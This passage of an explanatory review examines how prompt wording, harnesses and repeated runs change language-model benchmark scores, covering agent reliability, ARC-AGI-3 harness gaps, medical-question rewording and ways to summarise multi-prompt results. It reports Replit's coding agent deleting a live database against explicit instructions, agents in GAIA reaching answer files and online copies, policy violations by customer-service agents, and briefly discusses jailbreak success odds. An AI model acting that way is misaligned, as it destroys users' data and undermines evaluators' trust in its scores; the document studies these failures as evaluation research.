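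The conclusion is plausible, but the filter partly guarantees it. GPT-5.5 kept clauses that a strong model can identify as irrelevant, and other strong models then ignored them. A second model would have kept 36% of the same clauses instead of 12%, but the losses were negligible with that selection too. With only 117 questions, the stricter test could miss a real drop of a few points. Human raters would make the check more independent.

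We therefore can't assume that the early drops fully apply to current models. Even in 2024, GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points on questions with new names and numbers, which left little room for improvement. The rerun on newer models compared questions with and without the added clause, but did not test whether new numbers alone still lower scores. Grade-school problems are also so easy for these models that they could hide a weakness.

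### Equivalent versions of harder problems

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on much harder problems. Each model had to write a complete schedule for a factory, a construction project, a hospital ward or a university, without using outside software. In the factory problems, every job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs one machine to itself for a set time.

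The benchmark has 1,132 problems from established operations research collections. A program inserts each problem into sentence templates, so no language model can accidentally simplify it. The program can shuffle the constraints, change the setting and names, or reword a rule. These changes don't affect which schedules are valid. Another program checks every schedule against the rules, so the scoring doesn't depend on a reference wording. Sharma and Sharma also inspected 100 of the generated problems by hand.

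With all the variations applied, GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 55.9% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 for 8.9%. To isolate the effect of wording, Sharma and Sharma tested models on several equivalent versions of 470 problems and counted the rules each schedule broke. For 150 problems, they also generated several random versions of the same kind to measure how much results varied by chance. Models produced valid schedules less often on the varied versions, and for some models the number of broken rules changed by more than chance variation. Shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect.

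Current models can therefore still be sensitive to the form of a problem when it is hard enough. But a shuffled list of several hundred constraints would also be harder for a person, who would have to search for the rules that belong together, even though the two versions are logically equivalent. To learn how much of the drop is specific to language models, an evaluator would have to give people both versions, as was done with GSM1k's arithmetic problems.

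## Are agents and applied systems sensitive in the same way?

An agent builds on the results of its own earlier steps, so small differences can compound in a way they can't in a question-answering test that ends after one reply. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It finishes the task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If an awkward instruction lowers the chance per step to 97%, it finishes only 54% of the time. An ordinary benchmark might barely show the 2-point drop per step that causes this.

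Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice an error and try again. But an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still finish the wrong task.

An agent also reads much more than the user's request. At each step, the harness gives the model general instructions, tool descriptions, the results of earlier actions and part of the conversation so far. All of this is prompt text, so a change to the harness can affect an agent as much as a change to the user's wording. In Epoch AI's tests on software bugs, switching to a new harness moved scores by up to 15 points.

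### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records while following a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome.

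The simulated customer words the same request differently on each run, so repeated runs test whether an agent copes with both chance and ordinary variation in wording. The results can't separate the effects of the two.

To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. By contrast, pass@k, a common measure for programming tasks, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A programmer with good automatic tests can throw away the failed attempts and keep the one that works, but an airline can't throw away failed attempts at serving its customers.

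If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p,

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.9 and eight attempts, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, while pass@8 is almost 100%.

The 43% figure holds only if the agent has the same success rate on every task. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the success rate is the same on every task, so 43% is the lowest possible pass^8 for an agent that averages 90%.

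An evaluator can estimate a task's pass^k from n runs, c of which succeed, by dividing the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. If four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6.

On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A company can't work out from the 61% average which requests it could safely hand over.

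### Testing agents with reworded instructions

GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including much newer ones. They range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in 2026. The tests used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning.

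They ran each task five times with unchanged instructions. If p is the share of these runs that succeed,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The researchers then average over the tasks. The formula is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed. The term p(1 − p) is the within-item variance from Brittlebench, except that here the runs all have the same wording. An earlier version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, and the researchers corrected this after readers pointed out the mistake.

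To test wording, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The simulated customers in τ-bench also wrote their later messages in a matching style. The measure is

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with original instructions

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

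This ratio has two weaknesses. It compares averages, in which gains and losses can cancel. It is also capped at 1, so chance can lower a score below 1 but can't raise it above 1. If rewording had no effect and the uncapped ratio happened to be 0.95 on one benchmark and 1.05 on the other, the scores would be 0.95 and 1, which average less than 1.

Some of the rewordings also change the task. One printed example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, which makes the task easier by removing two steps of reasoning. Another example comes from a stronger level of rewording that the main results don't use. It changes a traveller's "3 checked bags" to three bags that the traveller will have along, which an agent could reasonably take for hand luggage. Such changes could raise or lower the measured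 robustness.

Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when instructions were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the structure of the tasks explains the difference. An airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent searching the web may start from a different query, find different pages and move further from the answer with each step. The results fit this account of compounding errors, but the researchers did not trace individual failures back to a misread instruction.

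The agents coped better with technical problems, and most recovered from timeouts, error messages and changes to data formats with little loss of accuracy. Over repeated runs, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but carry them out in different orders. This matters little to a customer who receives their refund, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

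Rabanser and colleagues combine three averages into one reliability score. The first covers consistency in outcomes, actions and costs, the second covers robustness to rewording, technical faults and new data formats, and the third measures how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They conclude that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

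The table shows the range of scores across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard. The correlations with accuracy are calculated from the dashboard's figures.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | – |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
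| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

More accurate agents were clearly more reliable overall. Reliability has a narrower range than accuracy partly because even a poor agent starts with a high score. The agent with 16.7% accuracy had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it kept failing the same tasks. The lowest overall reliability was 0.69, so the largest possible increase was 0.31, and the highest score was 0.18 above the lowest, or 58% of that increase. For accuracy, the equivalent figure was 76%. Accuracy still varied more, but the difference is smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

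Prompt robustness, by contrast, had almost no relation to accuracy. The most accurate agent kept 90% of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded, and so did an agent with 27.9% accuracy. With only 15 agents, chance differences could hide a weak relation, but these figures give no reason to expect more capable agents to cope better with rewording.

In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong. One is that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Another is that unreliability may stop mattering once agents hardly ever fail. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put that point at 99.9%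 to 99.999% accuracy, far above the best agent's 80%.

The results also depend on the harness, since the researchers used only one for each benchmark. While checking the GAIA harness, they found that agents could reach the answers in three ways, including through a file that contained them and copies of the benchmark online. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet also failed because of missing software. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version, but some earlier scores had reflected access to the answers or the missing software more than the model's ability.

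### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect an agent's score. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to find out by trial what each action does and what the goal is. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that it solved 60% of the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. The table gives the score in percent at each reasoning level.

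| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. When both use the same setting, the gap is about 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high". The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

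The harnesses differ in what the model can use from earlier steps. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, this harness replaces the older part with a condensed version (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem two months earlier for a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

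OpenAI was testing its own product, so it had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra confirm that the effect can be large. Those runs also suggest that saved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little or no reasoning to save, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference in how the harness handles the history, probably contributed.

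The two harnesses differ in more than wording. They present the same games but give the model different access to its own earlier work, as if one player could keep all her working and another only a short list of notes. They therefore fail Li and colleagues' first condition for equivalent questions, that both versions contain the same information. The gap of about 40 points shows how much GPT-6 Astra's performance depends on what it can remember, not that it contradicts itself.

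The right score to use depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. But identical conditions can still favour some models, just as one prompt layout can. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than models that rely on written notes. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

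Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake under either view. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so it still led, but by 55 points instead of 92.

The same issue affects the reliability study. Rabanser and colleagues ran the OpenAI models through the company's older interface, Chat Completions, which OpenAI advises developers not to use because the newer one makes it easy to keep the model's reasoning between steps. The newer OpenAI models might therefore have looked more reliable with another interface, but these results don't show by how much.

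### Rewording medical questions

Many applied systems don't act over many steps, but their errors can still do harm. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and three specialised in medicine (BioLlama 3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of medical multiple-choice questions. It changed the wording in two ways. The first replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia". The second was meant to change sentence structure, although the published procedure also replaces terms.

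For each version of the questions, the table gives the percentage of replies that were valid and the percentage of valid replies that followed the format instructions. Each condition had 100 questions.

| Model | Valid: original | Valid: synonyms | Valid: restructured | Format followed: original | Format followed: restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
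| Llama 3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 94.5 |
| BioLlama 3 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| BioBERT | 98.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 97.5 | 90.1 |

Valid replies fell by about 3 points with synonyms and by about 5 with restructured questions. The medical models did no better than the general ones. Alkaeed concludes that medical models are not inherently safe and that such unpredictability is unacceptable in healthcare.

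In one example, a model had to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel-shaped chest, and return the answer in a fixed data format. With the original wording, it correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When synonyms replaced words in the prompt, it gave the same diagnosis but labelled the field "My answer is" instead of "answer". When the question was restructured, it incorrectly chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs).

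These two errors would have different consequences in a hospital. A program looking for the field "answer" would find nothing in the second reply, so the failure would probably be obvious and someone could repeat the request. The third reply names a real disease that can also cause breathlessness, so a doctor who had not already considered the correct diagnosis might believe the reply and start the wrong treatment.

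The study's figures are too weak to estimate how often either would happen. It defines the first measure as the share of valid replies but discusses it as accuracy. Near-perfect accuracy would be surprising for GPT-3.5, which scored 67% on MMLU in Zheng and colleagues' tests. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are BERT-type models, which don't normally write replies, and Alkaeed used them without further training, so it is unclear how they followed formatting instructions more than 90% of the time.

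The synonyms are not always equivalent, either. One example replaces "auscultation", listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument for doing it. With 100 questions per condition, a 5-point drop is about five questions, and some of that drop could be chance.

The study's strongest claims go beyond its measurements. Its summary warns of wrong dosages and missed findings, but its results include no count of such errors. Its similarity scores would often miss them, as Alkaeed acknowledges, because a reply that omits the word "not" still closely resembles the correct one. On the study's scale, every figure in the table above counts as "very stable".

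Other evidence on medical questions is also mixed. Rewording hardly lowered average scores on the AMEGA clinical cases, but two models changed about a fifth of their answers in the public health test, and a patient is affected by an individual answer rather than the average score. In RAmBLA, a 2024 test on biomedical questions cited by Alkaeed, spelling mistakes hardly affected GPT-4, but irrelevant sentences lowered the performance of Llama 2 by 20% and Mistral by 38%.

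### Does wording change refusals and rule-following?

Safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or obeys rules. Like other benchmarks, they can miss sensitivity to wording if they word each request in only one way. Refusals clearly depend on wording to some extent, since people have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Neither the agent study nor the healthcare study measured whether refusals also change when a request is reworded with no intent to get around them.

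Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents broke rules, for example by charging a wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% to 99%, and recent models did best. Even at 99%, an agent would break rules in about 100 of 10,000 requests. But these figures show differences between models, not between prompt wordings. They also rely on a single judge model, GPT-4o, and judge models can be sensitive to the wording of their own instructions.

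Checking whether an agent completed its task can't replace such a measurement. Yao and colleagues point out that a τ-bench agent can reach the correct database state and still break the policy, for instance by processing a return before the customer confirms it.

Wording could affect whether an agent obeys a rule, as well as whether it refuses a request. In one widely reported case, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests with reworded instructions could have shown in advance whether the agent would obey the ban. That is plausible, but they matched their measures to known failures and did not retest the agent.

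For harmful requests, an average over wordings can understate the risk. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try many wordings and needs only one to work, so the relevant measure is like pass@k. If a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A determined attacker could do better by learning from each refusal.

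A model may reasonably refuse one wording of a request and accept another, because the wording can change the impression of who is asking and why. To test refusals fairly, an evaluator has to keep the request's apparent purpose the same in every version. The evaluator also needs to test rewordings of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe and consistent.

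## Which prompts should an evaluator run, and which number should be reported?

An evaluator who runs a benchmark with several prompts has to decide how to summarise the scores. The best, average and worst scores can be far apart, and each suits a different purpose. All three also depend on which prompts the evaluator chose.

### How 5,000 instructions changed the rankings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions that tell a model what to do with each item. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 5,044 paraphrases for 25 tasks, and an annotator judged 4,395 of them correct. Ten of these tasks came from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles. For another 14 tasks, the researchers used 7 to 12 human-written instructions per task.

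The main test covered 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, used 100 items for each instruction, and produced about 6.5 million results. A smaller test added four OpenAI models, for a total of 20 models and 39 tasks.

Changing one word could help one model and hurt another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction raised accuracy by an average of 46 points for Flan-T5-XL but lowered it by 28 for the smaller Flan-T5-large. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked which of two words was longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 4% suggests that the scoring script failed to recognise many of the replies. The BIG-bench tasks used exact matching, the kind of rule that Hua and colleagues criticised, so some of the variation may come from the scoring.

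To compare many rankings at once, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W. If m instructions each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of these sums, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose one instruction ranks three models 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3. The models' ranks sum to 3, 3 and 6. The squared differences between these sums and their average, 4, add up to 6, so W = 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75. With hundreds of instructions, W is nearly the same as the average of Spearman's ρ over all pairs of rankings.

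W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. The BIG-bench Hard prompts included an example of the expected answer format, which may have made replies easier to score and rankings more stable. But the tasks also differed, and the BIG-bench Hard tests covered only the 11 largest models.

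On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found at least one pair of instructions whose model rankings disagreed more than they agreed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 150 instructions form more than 11,000 pairs, and with 100 items per instruction, chance alone can reorder models with similar scores. W is the better guide because it uses all the instructions.

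### Maximum, average and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on what someone will use the model for. They define four quantities, with accuracy written as a number from 0 to 1:

- maximum = the highest accuracy with any single prompt
- average = the mean accuracy over all prompts
- saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)
- combined score = saturation × maximum

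In the earlier table of four items, each in four wordings, the accuracies were 75%, 50%, 50% and 50%. The maximum is 0.75 and the average is 0.5625, so saturation is 0.8125 and the combined score is 0.61.

The maximum is meant for a developer who builds a product around one fixed prompt and can search for a good one. The average is meant for companies presenting a new model, because a few unusually good or bad prompts barely affect it. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the combined score for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot, where both peak ability and stability matter.

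These summaries can favour different models. On an LMentry task about rhymes, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15, so their combined scores are about 0.32 and 0.30. A model that scored 0.45 with every prompt would have a combined score of 0.45 and rank above both. A developer with time to find the best prompt should still prefer Falcon-Instruct-7B or Vicuna-13B.

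The combined score also hides how much accuracy varies with wording. A model with an accuracy of 0.61 on every wording would have the same combined score as the model in the four-item example, which scores 0.75 on one wording and 0.50 on the rest. Reporting the maximum and average separately avoids this.

The maximum is also partly due to luck. Suppose 200 prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and an evaluator tests each one on its own random set of 100 items. The scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best would typically be about 73%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the chosen prompt again on new items.

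*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examined how often the same prompt wins when test conditions, such as the random seed, change. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of conditions. This instability does little harm if the leading prompts are about equally good, but it is a reason not to report the winner's score as the model's expected performance in use.

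### The worst wording of each question

The instructions in Mizrahi and colleagues' study apply to a whole task, but people who use a chatbot usually write each request from scratch. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested this situation with RobustAlpacaEval, a set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, which people checked and corrected. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the model's reply was better. A score of 50% means the two are equally good.

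For each request, the researchers took the lowest and highest of the 11 scores, then averaged each set over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% in the worst case and 54.9% in the best, a gap of 45.5 points. Its average was 29.2%.

Like the worst case in Thakur and colleagues' study, this one combines the most harmful wording of each request, so it is 25% in the four-item example even though no single wording scores below 50%.

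The gap depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. Cao and colleagues recalculated the results for Llama-2-70B-chat with fewer wordings, averaging over all possible selections.

| Wordings per request | Worst case (%) | Best case (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 54.1 | 44.2 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 |

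The researchers consider ten paraphrases enough because the figures change more slowly as wordings are added. But the last wording still widened the gap by 1.3 points, so a worst-case score means little unless the evaluator states how many wordings were tested. An inconsistent judge would also widen the gap, since the lowest of 11 noisy scores is usually below the true minimum.

Users can't easily avoid the bad wordings. Cao and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better reply. It chose correctly 59% of the time. ChatGPT did so 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Having the Llama models rewrite the requests lowered their average scores by 10 to 14 points.

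One method did raise the worst case. It averages the model's next-token probabilities across all 11 wordings to produce a single reply. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this reply scored 31.4%, slightly above the model's ordinary average. Because one reply serves every wording, the worst case rose by 22 points, but the best case fell to 31.4% too. The method also takes several times as much computation, and it can lower the average, which fell from 24.0% to 17.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

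### Who needs which number?

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest reporting quantiles of the scores over many prompts. The median shows typical performance. The 95% quantile, which only about one prompt in 20 exceeds, shows what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The 5% quantile shows what an unskilled user of a consumer product might get.

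The table matches these measures, and those of Mizrahi and Cao, to four situations.

| Situation | Most useful number | Four-item example |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can tune one fixed prompt | Best single prompt, retested on new items | 75% before retesting |
| A public leaderboard compares models | Average over prompts, with the range | 56%, from 50% to 75% |
| A user can't tune the prompt | Average, with a low quantile | 56%, and 50% for the worst wording |
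| An error could do serious harm | Share of items right under every wording | 25% |

The average suits a leaderboard partly because adding prompts changes it only if the new prompts are easier or harder than the old ones. Adding prompts can only raise the maximum score and lower the minimum, so neither is comparable between leaderboards that use different numbers of prompts.

If a user asks each question once, in wording similar to the test's, the average is also their chance of getting a right answer. The low quantile shows how much lower accuracy may be for people whose usual phrasing doesn't suit the model.

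In a high-risk setting, an average can hide the cases that matter. A hospital using the model from the four-item example would want to know that it could rely on the model only for item A. It would also need to run each wording several times, as with the pass^k measure for agents. A small test can't prove that a model is safe under every wording, but it can identify questions where the model fails under at least one tested wording and therefore needs supervision.

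### Estimating the scores from a fraction of the runs

Running all 14,000 or so test questions in MMLU with 100 templates would require 1.4 million runs. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate the 100 scores from a small share of them. The method borrows a model from educational testing, where a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the template takes the student's place. In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer to item j with template i is

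P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the item is. With θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance on an item with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 2. A better template, with θ = 1.5, raises these to 82% and 38%.

PromptEval works in four steps:

1. It selects pairs of templates and items at random, while keeping the number of runs roughly equal for every template and for every item.
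2. It runs the selected pairs and finds the values of θ and β that best fit the marks.
3. For each template, it keeps the real marks, fills in the predicted probability for every item that it did not run, and averages them all.
4. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median or any other quantile.

A template that happens to be tested on easy items doesn't get an inflated estimate, because results from other templates show that those items are easy. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons, or a numerical summary of its text, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

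Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry with 200 to 1,600 runs per task. On MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, 200 runs are about 1% of the full set, or two runs per template if there are 100 templates. Averaging two runs would give every template a score of 0%, 50% or 100%, which would make the templates look far more different than they are. PromptEval's estimates were generally much closer to the true scores than these averages.

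The researchers measured the error by sorting the true and estimated scores and averaging the differences between them. Estimates of the median were accurate with 200 runs, but the extreme quantiles usually needed more. For MMLU as a whole, they report accurate quantiles over 100 templates using the compute of two ordinary benchmark runs.

The simple formula assumes that a better template helps on every item. It would therefore give wordings 2 and 3 in the four-item example the same θ, although the model gets different items right with each. Such differences tend to cancel in a template's average, which PromptEval estimates. An evaluator still has to run all the wordings to find out which items the model gets right under every one.

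Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Scores averaged over the 57 subjects varied relatively little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the spread across templates averaged about 10 points for most models. A subject has only about 250 questions on average, so chance affects its score more, and changes in different subjects partly cancel in the overall score. An evaluator who publishes scores by subject therefore has more reason to use several prompts than one who publishes only the overall score.

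The method also works for a model judge's prompts. When GPT-4o mini judged four similar models, their ranking changed with 36 of 100 judging prompts.

### How many prompts are enough?

The answer depends on the number being estimated. If the scores of individual prompts have a standard deviation of s, the average over k randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of about s/√k. To estimate the average to within E points with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly

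k = (1.96 × s / E)²

With s = 5 and E = 2, an evaluator needs 24 prompts. With s = 1 and the same E, one prompt is enough. An evaluator can estimate s from a small pilot run. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing language models in software engineering, applies the same principle to repeated runs of one fixed prompt. It bases the number of runs on the precision needed and the cost, and rejects blanket rules such as always running a benchmark 100 times.

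The formula doesn't apply to the maximum or worst-case score, because neither has a fixed value that a sample of prompts quickly approaches. An evaluator who reports either score can only choose how many prompts to run and publish that number with it.

The formula also requires a random draw of prompts. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark in which each task involves several documents, lists the features of a prompt that could vary and the possible values of each, and a program then draws k versions of the test at random. According to Sadrieh, the DOVE dataset also varies several features together, including the instruction's wording, the separators, the labels of the answer options and the solved examples. Changing several features at once can reveal combinations that cause trouble even when each change is harmless alone.

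### Error bars when wordings share items

An evaluator who runs 500 items in ten wordings each gets 5,000 marks, but marks for the same item are correlated, because the model will probably fail a hard item in most wordings. Treating the marks as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

Suppose accuracy is 60%, so the total variance of the marks is 0.24, and 30% of that variance lies within items. The variance of the item averages is then 0.168. The standard error can be worked out in three ways:

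| Calculation | Formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per item | √(0.24 / 500) | 2.2 points |
| Ten wordings, wrongly treated as 5,000 independent marks | √(0.24 / 5,000) | 0.7 points |
| Ten wordings, grouped by item | √(0.168 / 500) | 1.8 points |

Adding nine more wordings of each question reduces the standard error only from 2.2 to 1.8 points. Putting the same effort into new questions would reduce it much more, but would not measure sensitivity to wording.

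Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend a clustered bootstrap, which gives the same result without a formula. A program draws 500 items at random from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the wordings of each item together and computes the average. It repeats this many times, and the error bar spans the middle 95% of the averages.

This calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the evaluator applies the same ten templates to every question, the choice of templates adds more. With a standard deviation of 5 points between templates, it contributes 5/√10 = 1.6 points, and the total standard error is about √(1.8² + 1.6²) = 2.4 points. A bootstrap includes this uncertainty only if it resamples the templates as well as the questions.

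### Which prompts belong in the test?

PromptEval requires a list of prompts to begin with, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose it. Jo and Wilson argue that this choice needs a theory of capability, meaning an explicit account of what a higher score is supposed to show. In the simplest version, based on classical test theory from psychology,

score on an item = ability on that item + effect of the wording + chance

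An evaluator who tests only one wording cannot separate the model's ability from the effect of that wording. If a model succeeds on an item 70% of the time over many runs, its ability could be 80% with a wording that lowers its success rate by 10 points, or 60% with one that raises it by 10.

Jo and Wilson get around this by assuming that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, so the average over a representative sample of wordings estimates the ability. The assumption also makes the ability depend on which wordings count as natural, and nobody knows the distribution of natural wordings exactly. For a chatbot that answers patients' questions, the distribution would include misspellings and everyday names for symptoms. If a hospital's software always inserts the data into the same template, neither belongs in the test.

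Jo and Wilson tried this on seven small open models and eight tasks, using 20 of Mizrahi and colleagues' paraphrases for each question. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the paraphrases by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the original wording of a task about cause and effect, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one, and the same happened with two Gemma models. Averaging over the paraphrases reversed both results. Jo and Wilson had expected the larger models to do better, so they find the new order more plausible, though the task has only 146 questions and chance may have contributed.

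Other theories would change which number is reported as well as which prompts are run. Item response theory, the source of PromptEval's formula, gives more credit for hard questions. In Jo and Wilson's tests, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Another family of statistical models breaks ability down into skills. For example, "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. If a paraphrase adds a double negative, a lower score might then show that the language model lacks a separate reading skill, while its arithmetic is unchanged.

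Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills the items involve, which sources of variation the test averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions change under a different theory. They don't claim that one theory is correct.

### The case for one fixed prompt

Running several prompts is expensive. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that their full test would cost thousands of dollars on GPT-4 alone, which is one reason they left OpenAI's models out of the main study. Testing agents can cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, so ten runs with different prompts would cost about $260,000.

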